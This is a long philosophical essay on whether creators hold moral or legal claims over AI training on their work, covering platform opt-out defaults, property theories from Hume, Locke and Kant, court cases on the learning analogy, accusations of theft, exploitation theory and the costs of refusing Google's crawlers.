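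How well a platform's default represents its customers depends on what they want. Suppose 600 of a platform's 1,000 shop owners object to training, 400 welcome it, and 2% of those who dislike the default change it. If the platform refuses training by default, 8 willing owners switch, and the signal is wrong for the other 392. If it allows training by default, 12 objectors switch, and the signal is wrong for the other 588. With 400 objectors and 600 willing owners, the numbers swap, and refusing by default is wrong for more owners. Nobody knows which case describes Shoptet. About 1% of its shops had a line permitting every use, so a few merchants did disagree with the default enough to change it.

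Wrongly agreeing for a user is a more serious mistake than wrongly refusing, though. A willing merchant whose platform refused for him can change the setting in time for the next model. Someone who objects can also opt out of the next model, but she can't remove her work from the current one. This is a good reason for a platform to refuse by default when it doesn't know what a user wants.

Ordinary ideas about acting for other people support the same conclusion. A hotel receptionist needs a guest's instructions to give a stranger the key to his room, but not to refuse. Refusing leaves the guest free to decide, even if he was expecting a visitor. However, the analogy assumes that people have a right to control the use of their data, as the guest does his room, and a developer who believes that training needs no permission will reject that assumption.

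A default refusal can affect a shop's sales as well as AI training. IdoSell's merchants have to switch a setting to "yes" before their robots.txt admits AI robots, so a shop could lose customers who look for products through AI assistants. Shoptet's default refuses only training and leaves AI answers unset. Lawenda points out that one changed default can make thousands of small shops visible or invisible to assistants, and the merchants may notice only a change in sales.

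The objection to LinkedIn's default is stronger, because it committed some people to something they would have refused and couldn't fully undo. A defender of platforms can't answer this objection by citing Shoptet. If leaving a setting untouched authorises a platform to speak for its users, it gives LinkedIn as much authority to agree as it gives Shoptet to refuse. A better defence of Shoptet is that a reversible refusal needs less authority than an irreversible permission. This defence doesn't assume that the merchants decided, and it doesn't apply to LinkedIn.

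European courts may have to rule on whether a platform's default opt-out counts as the rightholder's decision. EU copyright law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has reserved this use, and Lawenda considers it an open question whether a platform's default meets that condition. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg treated a picture agency's reservation as the photographer's, but the agency had a contractual licence from him. A shop platform that writes an opt-out into robots.txt has a weaker connection to the photographer whose pictures the shop displays. If the courts decided that such defaults don't count, about three quarters of the opt-outs on the Czech and Slovak lists could lose their legal effect.

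Lawenda says platforms can refuse by default and tell customers how to change the setting, ask every new customer to choose, or set nothing and leave it to the customer. He thinks refusing by default protects the most sites, while asking gives the clearest evidence of an informed choice. Asking seems the best of the three where a platform can do it, since an actual person makes the choice and it takes them a few seconds. For existing customers who don't reply, a refusal with a clear notice is easier to defend than silence, for the reasons the receptionist has.

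Even a perfect prompt about AI training would go to the site owner, who may not own what is on the site. If a fan runs a site that shows an illustrator's picture of a fox, the fan can tick a box allowing or refusing its use, and the illustrator won't know that anyone asked.

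## Do creators have a moral claim over training, or only the rights the law gives them?

The illustrator cares what happens to the fox because she thinks of it as hers. She may mean only that she owns the copyright. If so, a lawyer can tell her what rights that gives her, and she has no complaint if copyright doesn't cover training. Or she may mean that anyone who trains a model on the fox without asking wrongs her, whatever the law says. That is a moral claim, and she has to base it on something other than copyright law.

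### Property as a convention

Hume thought that people could possess things but not own them until they had rules about ownership. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (book 3, part 2, section 2), he argues that possessions are scarce and easy to take, so people who live together find that they all do better if they leave each other's things alone. Once most of them do this and expect the same in return, their possessions become property, and taking someone else's becomes theft.

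In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), the philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel apply this idea to tax. They argue that a person owns what the whole system of rules, taxes included, leaves her with. Many people think their salary before tax is their own money and the government takes some of it. Murphy and Nagel reply that nobody would have such a salary without the courts, contract law and police that taxes pay for.

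Copyright fits this view even better than land does, because legislators wrote it and keep rewriting it. The British statute of 1710 gave the author of a new book 14 years, and another 14 if he was still alive when those ended. In the United States and Canada, a new novel now stays in copyright until 70 years after its author's death, as Brown, Lamb and Byl note in *Don't train your model on my novel*. The uses that copyright covers have changed too. In 1853 Harriet Beecher Stowe sued a Philadelphia publisher over an unauthorised German translation of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. She lost, because American copyright didn't cover translations until Congress extended it to them in 1870.

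On the conventionalist view, the publisher took nothing that belonged to Stowe, and a developer takes nothing that belongs to the illustrator unless the law gives her control over training. In *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, the blogger giovanh (2025) calls such control a "learning right", which an owner could withhold or license separately from the right to view or copy a work, and remarks that rightholders often talk as if they already had it. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) describes a mistake that can lead people to talk this way, the "if value, then (property) right" fallacy. The fox is worth something to a developer, but it doesn't follow that the illustrator owns that value. Similarly, a café next to a popular theatre gets customers from the theatre's audience but doesn't owe the theatre a share of its income.

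I think this shows that a creator can't prove she has a claim over training just by pointing out that the work is hers. It doesn't show that the rules are fair. Under English common law, a wife's wages belonged to her husband until Parliament changed the rule in 1870. A wife who complained in 1860 couldn't say that her husband was breaking the rules of property, but she was right to complain. Murphy and Nagel would agree, because they want people to judge a system of property by whether it is just. They object only to judging it by how well it protects what people supposedly owned beforehand. The illustrator can still argue that she ought to have a say over training, but she needs a reason other than that the work is hers.

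Some of a creator's claims don't look like property claims. A student who hands in a sonnet by Keats as his own does something wrong, although nobody owns the sonnet and Keats loses nothing. Impersonation is similar. In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze (2024) describes how far-right trolls altered Sarah Andersen's popular webcomic to carry racist messages, and she had to explain to angry readers that she hadn't written them. She later learned that image generators could imitate parts of her style. The trolls would have wronged her just as much if she had sold the copyright years earlier.

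Authors also try to set standards that go further than the law. Around New Year 2025, Brown and colleagues checked the copyright pages of recent books on Amazon Canada's lists and found a statement forbidding AI training in 29 of 187 bestsellers and 13 of 77 new releases. They think these statements probably have no legal force, but that a lawful use may still be immoral. Writers, they note, already shame one another for things no court would punish, such as basing a story too closely on somebody else's life. A conventionalist can accept this, since such standards are also customs. But so far this is a custom among authors that developers have not adopted.

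### Labour

The oldest argument that creators have a claim over their work is that they made it. Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* that each person owns himself and therefore his labour. When he works on something that nature left in common, he mixes his labour with it and makes it his own, at least where "enough, and as good" remains for others. Goetze extends this argument to art, where the commons consists of language, stories, techniques and old works in the public domain, and an artist who makes something new out of them owns the result. On this view, a developer who trains on that work without permission is like a baker who makes a cake with stolen grain, because the baker also did some work but had no right to the grain.

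Robert Nozick asked whether I would come to own the sea by pouring my can of tomato juice into it, or would just waste my juice. Locke doesn't explain why, when I mix something I own with something I don't, I should gain the second thing rather than lose the first.

A more serious problem for creators is that copying a drawing doesn't take it away from its owner. The farmer can't eat the grain the baker took, but the illustrator still has her fox after a developer copies it, and can go on selling prints. In "Justifying Intellectual Property" (1989), Edwin Hettinger argues that this puts the burden of justification on those who want exclusive rights, because any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Seana Shiffrin goes further in "Lockean Arguments for Private Intellectual Property" (2001). Locke began with a world that everyone held in common, and he needed private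 ownership because nobody can eat an apple without keeping others from eating it. People can enjoy a story without anyone owning it, so on Shiffrin's reading, Locke's own premises count against strong rights over ideas and stories.

Hettinger accepts that labour can deserve a reward, but he denies that the reward must be ownership of the thing made. It could be a fee, a prize, public money or recognition. If I dig my neighbour's car out of the snow, she may owe me thanks and perhaps a favour, but I don't get a say in where she drives. I think this is the right way to read the labour argument. An illustrator whose years of practice help a company build something profitable has a fair case for a share of the profit, but a much weaker case for forbidding the use, because the copying leaves her with everything she had.

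She may lose commissions later if clients use the model instead. But that loss comes from competition, and a rival who had never seen the fox could also cause it.

### Personality and moral rights

Other philosophers start from the connection between a work and the person who made it. In a 1785 essay on unauthorised publishing, Kant treats a book as the author's speech to the public through a publisher, so a pirate printer wrongs the author by making him speak without his agreement. Hegel argues in his *Philosophy of Right* that people must put their will into things to be free persons at all, and that an author may sell copies of a book without giving up control over reproducing it.

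Many legal systems recognise rights of this kind, which lawyers call moral rights and distinguish from the economic right to sell copies. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, has included them since 1928. It lets authors claim authorship of their work and object to distortions or other treatment of it that would harm their honour or reputation. They keep both rights after selling the economic ones. *Sharing Research Data and Intellectual Property Law* adds that moral rights are personal to the author and can't be acquired by anyone else, and that an author may also ask not to be named. So if the illustrator sold the economic rights to the fox to a magazine, the magazine can license the fox for training, but it can't license anyone to present it as someone else's work.

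Karla Ortiz, an artist Goetze quotes, said of the data in image generators, "That data is my artwork, that's my life." Bryan-Kinns, Bunz and Collett's *BRAID Researchers' Response to the UK AI & Copyright Consultation* cites a survey of more than 13,500 authors in which 91% said that developers should ask their permission. Caterina Moruzzi, who contributed to the response, argues that an opt-out default affects creators' moral rights because it assumes that others may use their work.

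Training does little of what these theories condemn. Kant objects to the pirate because he speaks to the public in the author's name. A developer who trains on a novel doesn't publish it, and nobody takes the training for the novelist's speech. Kant also says that someone who reworks a book enough to issue it under his own name does the author no wrong. He thinks the lawful owner of a work of art may copy it and sell the copies, because he regards a picture as a thing and not a speech, so his argument would give the illustrator no claim. Article 6bis has the same limit, because adjusting a model's parameters doesn't harm anyone's reputation, though the illustrator's may suffer later if the model puts her name on something ugly.

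Works also differ in how much of their author's personality they express. A memoir expresses a good deal of it, while a product photograph of a kettle expresses hardly any. The web contains far more material like the photograph, so a right based on self-expression wouldn't cover most of what crawlers collect.

Kant's argument does bear on training when the work is unpublished. A diarist who has shown her diary to nobody has not decided to speak. French law separately protects an author's right to decide whether to release a work. If a hacker steals the diary and a developer trains on it, the diarist can object even if the model never repeats a word, because someone else has made that decision for her. An illustrator who has put a drawing of a fox on her website can't make the same objection, because she has already chosen to release it.

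### Incentives and public benefit

The United States Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights for limited times "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". On this view, copyright is a tool for promoting that progress. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* gives the standard reasoning that, because writing a book costs a lot and copying one costs little, no rational person would pay to create one without exclusive rights.

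Suppose a novelist will write her next book if she expects to earn at least $30,000 from it, and she expects $34,000. Then cheap novels written by AI reduce her expected income to $28,000, so she takes a different job and readers lose a book. A training fee or a grant of $2,000 would be enough for her to write it. A right to refuse training would help only if developers paid her for a licence. If they trained on other people's novels instead, AI novels would still compete with hers and she would still expect $28,000.

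The need to encourage new work is therefore a stronger reason to pay creators than to give them a veto over training. It is not a reason to do either for a book finished in 2015, because the book has already been written, although a government that breaks its promises to past authors may discourage future ones.

A defender of copyright could argue that the law should count all the harm that models do to writers' income. *The New Art Forgers* (Geddes, 2026) describes how large a change this would be. Since the mid-nineteenth century, a work has infringed an earlier one only if the two are substantially similar. Under the newer theory of market dilution, the test is whether a model's output floods the market for works of the same kind, even if it isn't similar to any of them. But thriller writers who learned from one another also crowd one another's market, and nobody thinks they should stop.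 Some further difference between models and people is needed to justify counting dilution only against models.

The incentive argument could also work against creators. It justifies paying authors by what they produce, so if machines can supply enough novels to satisfy readers, it gives no reason to keep paying people to write them. Zachary Catanzaro anticipates this and concludes that copyright should concentrate on moral rights instead. That would keep human authors at the centre of the law, but it would protect them less well against training, for the reasons that Kant's pirate illustrates.

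Paying the illustrator as an incentive doesn't recognize the kind of moral claim that matters to her. If society could get more and better pictures by paying her nothing, someone who cared only about incentives would have to say that society owed her nothing.

### Does a model learn as a reader does?

All three grounds so far would have to let people go on learning from one another's work, and developers argue that training deserves the same freedom. As the Prindle Institute (2024) sets out the argument, people may use the works they come across for knowledge and inspiration, and a model differs from a person only in how much it takes in and how fast. Neither difference matters morally or legally, the argument goes, so the companies do nothing wrong. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in the answer, makes a related argument in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*.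 It says that once publishers decide to make information public, readers are free to learn from it and make new things with what they learned.

Two judges have disagreed about whether training a model is like teaching a person. *Metaphors we judge (AI) by* (Smit, 2026) recounts that in a suit against Anthropic, the authors' own lawyer likened training to teaching a person to read and write, hoping to show that authors could forbid it. Judge Alsup, who had also dismissed X's case against Bright Data, used the comparison against them. He reasoned that authors can't charge people each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing, and that the complaint about competition was like complaining that schools teach children to write well. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy". He said that teaching children to write is nothing like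 building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

Smit thinks Alsup took a metaphor literally. If learning is free and training is learning, then training is free, but Smit thinks the second premise is only a figure of speech. This objection is too quick, because the developer only needs training to resemble human learning in whatever respect makes human learning free. Smit concedes in a footnote that Alsup may have had something like this in mind without saying so.

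Scientists don't yet know how similar AI training is to human learning. *The New Associationism* (2026) grants that today's systems differ profoundly from human minds, but takes AI as a possible model of how people learn because there is no well-developed theory of the mechanisms of human learning to compare these systems with. Cybernetic Forests' *The Guild of St. Luke* argues that training lacks the feedback that apprentice painters got from teachers and fellow artists. Training does include a kind of correction, since software measures every error and adjusts the model. Nobody looks at the result and tells the model that a fox's legs are too short, but I can't see why an artist should have a claim against someone who learns from their work without a good teacher.

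It is more useful to ask what human learners are free to do. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) reports the US Copyright Office's point, made in May 2025, that a student who wants to learn from a library's books may borrow them but may not copy them all instead. Smit reports that law professors supporting the authors in the Meta case argued similarly that if training is just like reading, it earns no special exemption, because reading for knowledge has never by itself entitled anyone to free copies. This is a good argument against training on pirated books, but a weaker one against training on the gardening blog, which any reader may learn from without paying.

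The argument's weakest step concerns quantity. One common dataset for image generators holds nearly five billion captioned pictures. Someone who looked at a new picture every second for 16 hours a day would need well over two centuries to see them all. Quantity can matter morally even when each act is innocent. My neighbour may notice what time I come home, but a company that records when everyone in the city comes home is doing something different, even though each entry in its records is something a neighbour could have seen.

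Still, scale gives no single creator much of a claim. Removing one picture of a fox from a collection of five billion leaves the model practically the same. If the effect of the whole collection troubles us, the natural remedies also apply to the whole collection, such as limits on what companies may build or payments to creators as a group. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* cites speed and scale as the reason for a new right over training. Under this "learnright", as Eastwood explains in *How 'learnrights' would compensate creators for AI model training*, copyright holders could license their works for training and claim part of the revenue. Its supporters openly propose to create the right, so a conventionalist can accept their logic and still debate whether the right is a good idea.

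### Does training use what the creator expressed?

Developers have a second argument that doesn't depend on learning. Copyright protects expression, such as a novelist's sentences or the lines of a drawing, but not facts or ideas. A search engine copies whole pages just to record which words occur where, and nobody reads those copies for pleasure. Developers argue that training similarly makes copies for software to process and extracts statistical patterns, so it doesn't use anyone's work for its expression.

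The Copyright Office rejected this for models that generate expressive content. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* quotes the Office's example that developers choose aesthetic images for training "because those images lead to aesthetic outputs". Developers also rely on older cases in which companies copied video games to learn how to make competing ones. According to Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position*, the Office thought those cases were different because the companies wanted functional material, whereas training copies give access to expressive material.

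The Office's distinction makes sense to me, and it means the answer depends on the model. The illustrator's skill makes her pictures of foxes more useful for training an image generator, but not for training a watermark detector.

Yet a defender of training has a better argument. Even if a generator benefits from an artist's expression, most of what it keeps may be things that copyright has always left free, such as her way of suggesting fur with a few strokes, which any art student may learn from her. Models do sometimes keep more, and Goetze cites experiments in which image generators produced near-duplicates of training pictures. But these were uncommon, and a creator can object to a duplicate without objecting to training as such.

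The argument that a model learns as a reader does is hard to reconcile with the argument that training is a non-expressive use, because people read novels for their expression. A developer's lawyer may still plead both and say that training is permitted either way. But training could depend on what creators expressed without being an act of reading, and then neither the freedom to read nor the justification for search engines would apply to it.

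### Freedom of thought

In "The Right to Restrict AI Training" (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2026), the philosopher James H. McIntyre tries to find a right that would restrict models but not human readers. Jonas Bozenhard summarises and answers McIntyre's arguments in "Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training" (2026), published in the same journal.

In his first argument, McIntyre supposes that creators have rights as broad as a patent holder's, which let an inventor stop others from using an invention, not only from copying it. Such a right would seem to let a novelist forbid people to learn from her novel. McIntyre replies that people have a right to freedom of thought, which usually outweighs hers. A model has no moral status and therefore no such right, so nothing outweighs the novelist's right in its case. This would explain why people may learn from the novel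 without her permission but a model may not be trained on it, even if both learn in exactly the same way. That matters to McIntyre because he doubts that anyone can name a morally relevant difference in how they learn.

But the argument only shows when a patent-like right would give way, not that creators have one, and McIntyre ends up sceptical that they do. A further difficulty, I think, is that the people who build and use models have freedom of thought, even though the models don't. A literary scholar who runs a program over ten thousand novels to see how adjective use changed is thinking with the help of a machine, and it would be strange if she lost her freedom of thought by using one. McIntyre could reply that a company selling subscriptions isn't exercising its freedom of thought. That may be right, but then the company's purpose makes the difference, not the model's lack of moral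 status.

McIntyre prefers a second argument. Just as an art gallery may let visitors look but forbid photography, he says, a website's owner may admit ordinary browsers but forbid crawlers that collect training data. Creators who don't own the site can negotiate with the owner for protection.

Bozenhard objects that few artists could negotiate anything. They depend on galleries for buyers and reputation, and on large platforms for an audience. A platform can change its rules or train its own models on what they post. The problem is clearer in the fox example, where McIntyre's second argument gives the fan the right to keep crawlers away from the fan page. The argument is a sound defence of a site owner's refusal, but it gives the illustrator no claim of her own.

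Bozenhard's alternative is "inspirational responsibility", creators' responsibility for how they use other creators' work. It is partly moral, as when we blame plagiarists, and partly aesthetic, as when we praise James Joyce for what he made of the *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*. Human artists can also give reasons for what they borrowed. Bozenhard argues that a model can't bear this responsibility because it isn't a person and nobody can sensibly praise it, blame it or ask it to justify itself. He thinks creative life depends on this responsibility, and that this gives us a reason to restrict training but not human learning.

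Bozenhard is right that people can answer for what they make and models can't. But a camera can't answer for its pictures either, and we hold the photographer responsible rather than restrict the camera. Bozenhard considers whether developers could answer for what goes into a model, but worries that responsibility would be spread over too many people. That seems less of a problem when a single company trained the model on a dataset it chose. The company can say what it used and why, and a user who asks for a picture in Andersen's style can answer for that request. Bozenhard leaves open what property right his idea could support. As it stands, his argument is a good reason for developers and users to give credit and explain themselves, but it does little to show that they need permission.

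### Is training theft?

Goetze defends many artists' accusation that AI image generators are built on theft, arguing that developers steal creative labour. Goetze grants that nobody has stolen the pictures as a burglar would, and that plagiarism is a problem with some outputs rather than with training in general.

The usual reply is that theft has to deprive someone of something, as Bonner (2026) argues in *Changing the Conversation on Art + AI*. Goetze answers that theft is essentially using what belongs to someone else without their consent. This is reasonable, because if my neighbour takes my bicycle every night and returns it before I wake, he still ought to ask, even though I lose nothing.

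Goetze's bigger problem is that artists constantly borrow from one another, so if unlicensed borrowing is theft, nearly all art is theft. Goetze tries to solve this by distinguishing developers from artists. One difference, as in Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, is in what people expected. Artists shared their work for other artists to learn from, not for building image generators, so developers needed to ask permission. Another difference is in who gains and who loses. Image generators work so fast and on such a scale that they take away artists' chance to earn a living, and the gains go to companies that were already rich. Goetze adds that taking from the powerless on this scale undermines their self-respect and repeats the pattern of colonial conquest.

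The best answer to the distributive argument is that the injustice it describes doesn't depend on taking anyone's work. If a developer trained an image generator only on paintings from before 1900 and on pictures it commissioned for a good wage, then sold cheap illustrations, our illustrator would lose the same clients to the same sort of company. Her position would be just as bad and just as unfair, though nobody had used her work. Goetze says in a footnote that one type of image generator would avoid the ethical faults in question if its developer trained it on public domain or licensed pictures. If displacement were the fault, changing the training data wouldn't avoid it. Goetze also says that royalties would leave the unjust distribution in place, which again suggests that unlicensed copying isn't the source of the injustice. People displaced by machines may well have a claim on the rest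 of us, but so did weavers and typesetters, who didn't need to show that the machines had used their work.

The argument from expectations remains. It is strong for a portfolio that a developer copied in 2021, when hardly any artist knew that such a use existed, but it weakens with time. An illustrator who posts a new drawing of a fox in December 2026 probably knows that developers will train on it if they can, so the old expectation no longer protects her. Goetze could say that companies can't cancel artists' understanding merely by ignoring it for long enough. That seems right, but the argument then needs a standard for deciding which expectations deserve respect, whatever people actually expect. The labour argument was supposed to supply that standard by showing that artists own this use of their work, but Hettinger and Shiffrin's objections to it are as strong here as they were before.

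### Creators who welcome training

Any moral claim over training made on behalf of creators in general has to allow for those who don't want it. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known licences for sharing work freely, advises people to share openly and not to use its licences to keep AI out. Shanna Hollich (2026) says in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* that restrictive licences do little to stop AI and get in the way of human reusers. Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt, worries that if sites can block crawlers that don't identify themselves, they will start charging everyone for access, and the open web will close.

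*Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) describes artists who train models themselves, building their own tools and collecting or licensing their own datasets. Other creators take a practical view. When publishers began asking academic authors to agree to training, a commenter at Leiter Reports (2025) saw no obvious answer. The commenter thought authors could at most get some money by agreeing or take a public stand by refusing, and that mass refusals might help the companies lobby for a law that made permission unnecessary.

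People who welcome training may still want something in return. Hollich calls the status quo unsustainable because developers benefit from shared collections while their crawlers raise costs for the people who maintain them. Creative Commons is working on a contract for developers who want bulk access and on ways to show how a model is connected to its sources, with a public test planned for early 2027. It admits that nobody can generally trace a generated answer back to particular works. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) observes that an artist may like AI tools but reject the business models behind them, and quotes one who wanted a tax on AI art made with artists' work.

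Some creators are glad to have their work used for training. Training without permission can't wrong them in quite the way it wrongs creators who would have refused, which is a problem for the view that it wrongs every creator. Their attitude doesn't undermine a claim to payment or credit, which many of them make themselves.

### Veto, payment or credit

Suppose a developer pays the illustrator a fair fee for the fox, lists her among its sources and stops its model from imitating her, but never asks her permission. Does she still have a complaint?

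If the artist's claim rests on labour, she has already had her reward. If it rests on incentives, the fee gives her a reason to keep drawing, as a grant would have. If it rests on personality, she is owed credit and protection against impersonation, and she has both. She would also be owed a veto over training if the fox were a private sketch she had never released. Goetze would say she still has a complaint because the fox belongs to her, but that assumes the control over training that the argument needs to establish.

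| Ground | Veto over training on published work | Payment | Credit and protection from impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | No | Yes | Some, as a form of reward |
| Personality | No, but yes for unpublished work | No | Yes |
| Incentives | Only if a veto gets more works made | Yes, for future work | Only where it encourages creators |
| Freedom of thought (McIntyre) | Only if creators have patent-like rights | No | No |
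| Inspirational responsibility (Bozenhard) | Not yet | No | Yes |
| Past expectations (Goetze) | For older work, if creators own this use of it | For older work | No |
| Displacement (Goetze) | No | Not for training, though perhaps public support | No |

Her case is stronger if she has said no. Bonner recounts that the Lakota leader Crazy Horse refused to let anyone photograph him and asked, "Would you imprison my shadow too?" A photographer who takes the picture anyway deprives Crazy Horse of nothing and may not share his beliefs, but treats a clear and serious wish as if it didn't count. The photographer gives up one picture by respecting that wish, and a developer that leaves out one fox gives up even less.

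This reason to honour a refusal doesn't depend on ownership. But like a "no leaflets" sign, it protects only people who have refused, so the illustrator who has said nothing can't use it to stop training. Her claims to payment and credit, however, don't depend on her refusing, and a developer doesn't settle them by showing that she could have opted out.

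## Can creators be exploited if they could have refused, or were paid?

People agree to bad deals when they have nothing better, and someone who profits from that may be exploiting them. A developer who owes the illustrator something for the fox may therefore be exploiting her even if she accepted $5 and signed an agreement, or knew about the opt-out and didn't use it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. A chess player who exploits a weak defence does nothing wrong, so creators' complaint depends on what makes an advantage unfair. Philosophers disagree about that, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about AI training.

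### How a willing seller can be exploited

Locke's *Venditio*, a short paper on prices from 1661, describes a merchant who meets a ship in distress and charges its captain £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. The captain agrees because he may otherwise lose the ship. Locke thought the merchant acted unjustly, because he based the price on the captain's desperation rather than on the market.

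The captain may genuinely agree to the sale. It leaves him better off than he would be without an anchor, but £4,900 worse off than if he had bought one at the usual price. Most philosophers of exploitation make this second comparison, so they think a sale can exploit someone who agreed to it and gained from it.

Alan Wertheimer's view in *Exploitation* (1996) is close to Locke's. He defines a fair price as what something would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side lacks information or faces undue pressure. He doesn't judge fairness by who gains more from the sale. On an equal-shares test, the captain would be exploiting the merchant, because he values his ship at far more than £5,000 and so gets most of the benefit. On Wertheimer's test, the fair price for the illustrator's pictures is what developers would pay if many of them competed for pictures and the sellers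 knew what the pictures were for. If that price is $50, a developer who pays her $5 exploits her.

In the economist John Roemer's theory, the rest of society exploits a group if it dominates that group, and if the group would do better and the rest worse were the group to withdraw with a specified set of assets. Medieval serfs would have gained by leaving with their own land and labour, because they would no longer have had to pay a lord. A serf might still have accepted his lord's terms because eviction was worse, but Roemer compares the serf's position with what it would be under a different distribution of property, not with eviction.

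To apply Roemer's test to creators, we have to say what they could take with them if they withdrew. If they could take control over training on their work, developers would lose nearly everything they trained on; otherwise, creators would have nothing to withdraw. We therefore have to settle who owns what before we can use the test to decide whether creators are exploited.

On Hillel Steiner's related account, a deal is exploitative when a past injustice lets one side gain more, and the other less, than they otherwise would have. Suppose copying portfolios in 2021 without notice was unjust. A developer who offers the illustrator a licence in 2026 can offer less because it already has a good model. On Steiner's account, that would be exploitation. Matt Zwolinski objects that a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house after an arson attack profits from an injustice but doesn't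 exploit the owner. This objection doesn't apply to the illustrator, because the injustice made her terms worse.

Nicholas Vrousalis argues that one person exploits another when he gets her to treat his power over her as a reason to do something that enriches him, even if the price is fair. Richard Arneson replies that a hungry customer who buys a sandwich at an ordinary price is also slightly in the seller's power, yet nobody wrongs her. Vrousalis's account fits a website that lets a search company train on its pages because the company sends it most of its readers, but it fits the illustrator poorly if a developer just copied her fox, since she did nothing in response to anyone's power.

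Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue that when we deal with someone whose basic needs are unmet, we should help to meet those needs, and that an exploiter treats them as a chance for profit. An illustrator behind on her rent who sells the training rights to ten years of work for $200 has this sort of complaint. A newspaper group doesn't, although someone can also cheat the rich, for example by buying a yacht from them for far too little. The account also doesn't set a price for small sales. A customer who buys one apple from a poor stallholder surely doesn't have to cover her needs for a year, and it is just as unclear how much an AI developer should pay for one drawing among millions.

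Benjamin Ferguson adds that a person exploits someone only if he believes that his gains wrong them, or is negligent in failing to believe it. A student who scraped pictures in 2015 for a class project would probably not meet this condition. A company that has read years of artists' complaints has less excuse, though it may sincerely think the complaints are mistaken.

### How can a good deal be worse than none?

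Suppose the merchant had no duty to sell his anchor to anyone. If he had sailed past, the captain would have lost his ship. The sale at £5,000 left both men better off, so it is hard to see how it could be worse than sailing past.

Wertheimer calls the principle behind this puzzle the non-worseness claim. The claim is that if one person has a right not to deal with another, then a deal that benefits both, has both people's consent and harms nobody else can't be morally worse than no deal. A developer could likewise argue that it didn't have to license the fox, and that the illustrator is $5 richer because it did.

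One response is to accept the claim and blame exploiters less. Zwolinski has defended people who sell generators at inflated prices after a disaster, since we seldom blame those who stayed at home and sold none. *Exploitation, Social Justice* points out that we could instead blame neglect more. It cites the economist Joan Robinson's remark that workers whom no capitalist exploits are far more miserable than those whom one does. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* raises the possibility that we should sometimes allow a wrong because allowing it does more good.

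Most exploitation theorists doubt the claim itself. One good reason is that a right not to deal with someone doesn't include a right to deal on any terms. A restaurant owner needn't open on Sundays, but if he does, he owes fair treatment to the staff he hires. If he pays them half the usual wage because they are immigrants who can't find other work, they have a complaint, even though they would have earned nothing had he stayed closed.

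The non-worseness claim covers little of what happens in AI training. A creator who said nothing has usually not consented, and she gains nothing from being included, because she could use the same chatbot if the developer had left her work out. A creator who signed a licence has consented and gains from the deal, but it may harm others.

Suppose that a developer offers each of 100,000 illustrators $50 to train a model on their work, and that if they all accept, the model will cost each of them $1,000 a year in lost commissions. If one illustrator refuses, the model is practically as good and she loses the $1,000 anyway. So each has a reason to take the $50, whatever the others do, and after a year they are all $950 worse off than if everyone had refused. Each illustrator signs voluntarily and gains by signing, but the developer can't claim that the deals harm nobody else.

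### What a refusal costs

A site can block OpenAI's or Anthropic's training crawler without affecting its place in Google's results. Refusing Google is more complicated, because Google also runs the search engine and now answers many searches itself. It does this through AI Overviews, which are summaries at the top of the results page, and AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot.

| What the site does | What it loses | What it doesn't prevent |
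|---|---|---|
| Blocks Google's search crawler | Visits from ordinary search results | Training on copies obtained elsewhere |
| Leaves Google's AI search features | All links and visits from AI Overviews and AI Mode | Training |
| Refuses Google-Extended, or uses the shared training signal once Google supports it | Links and visits from Gemini's grounded answers | Use of its pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode |

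Google includes sites in its AI search features unless they opt out. A site that opts out will get no traffic or impressions from those features, according to Google's instructions, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls*. Its ordinary ranking doesn't change, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, but the setting has no effect on AI training. Google directs operators who want to opt out of training to Google-Extended.

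A site that refuses Google-Extended, or uses the shared signal that Google plans to read the same way, is also left out of Gemini's grounded answers. In the announcement that Schwartz quotes, John Mueller wrote that sites that specifically allow Google-Extended are eligible for clicks from Gemini. Allowing it also lets Google train on their pages, so an operator can't use these controls to accept visitors from Gemini and refuse training.

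Google defended this arrangement to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google argued that separate controls would let publishers free-ride by opting in to grounding to keep their traffic while opting out of the training that makes the products possible. The CMA did not require Google to separate grounding from training outside search, saying it had seen no evidence that this was necessary to address its concerns.

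Losing visits from Gemini may not matter much to an illustrator with a small site, but it is a greater risk for a news site that depends on being found through Google, particularly as people get more of their answers from AI.

### Who can afford to walk away

Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026 in a suit by the Hungarian publisher Like Company over Gemini's summaries of news articles. He proposed that publishers should be able to act against chatbots that get around their blocks, or whose answers are so recognisably close to an article that readers don't need the article. He wrote that this would leave publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. The court doesn't have to follow his opinion.

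Thibault Schrepel, in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), asks whether the weaker side can effectively refuse. Economists would look at each side's outside option, meaning what it can do if the deal fails. Szpunar notes that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher who blocks them may affect how its site appears in search. He takes this as a reason not to treat an open site as consent. Schrepel argues that it also undermines the strong bargaining position the opinion assumes, because the publisher risks losing most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use other publishers' work.

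Schrepel counts 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. None of the 34 cites a competition authority, although five authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020.

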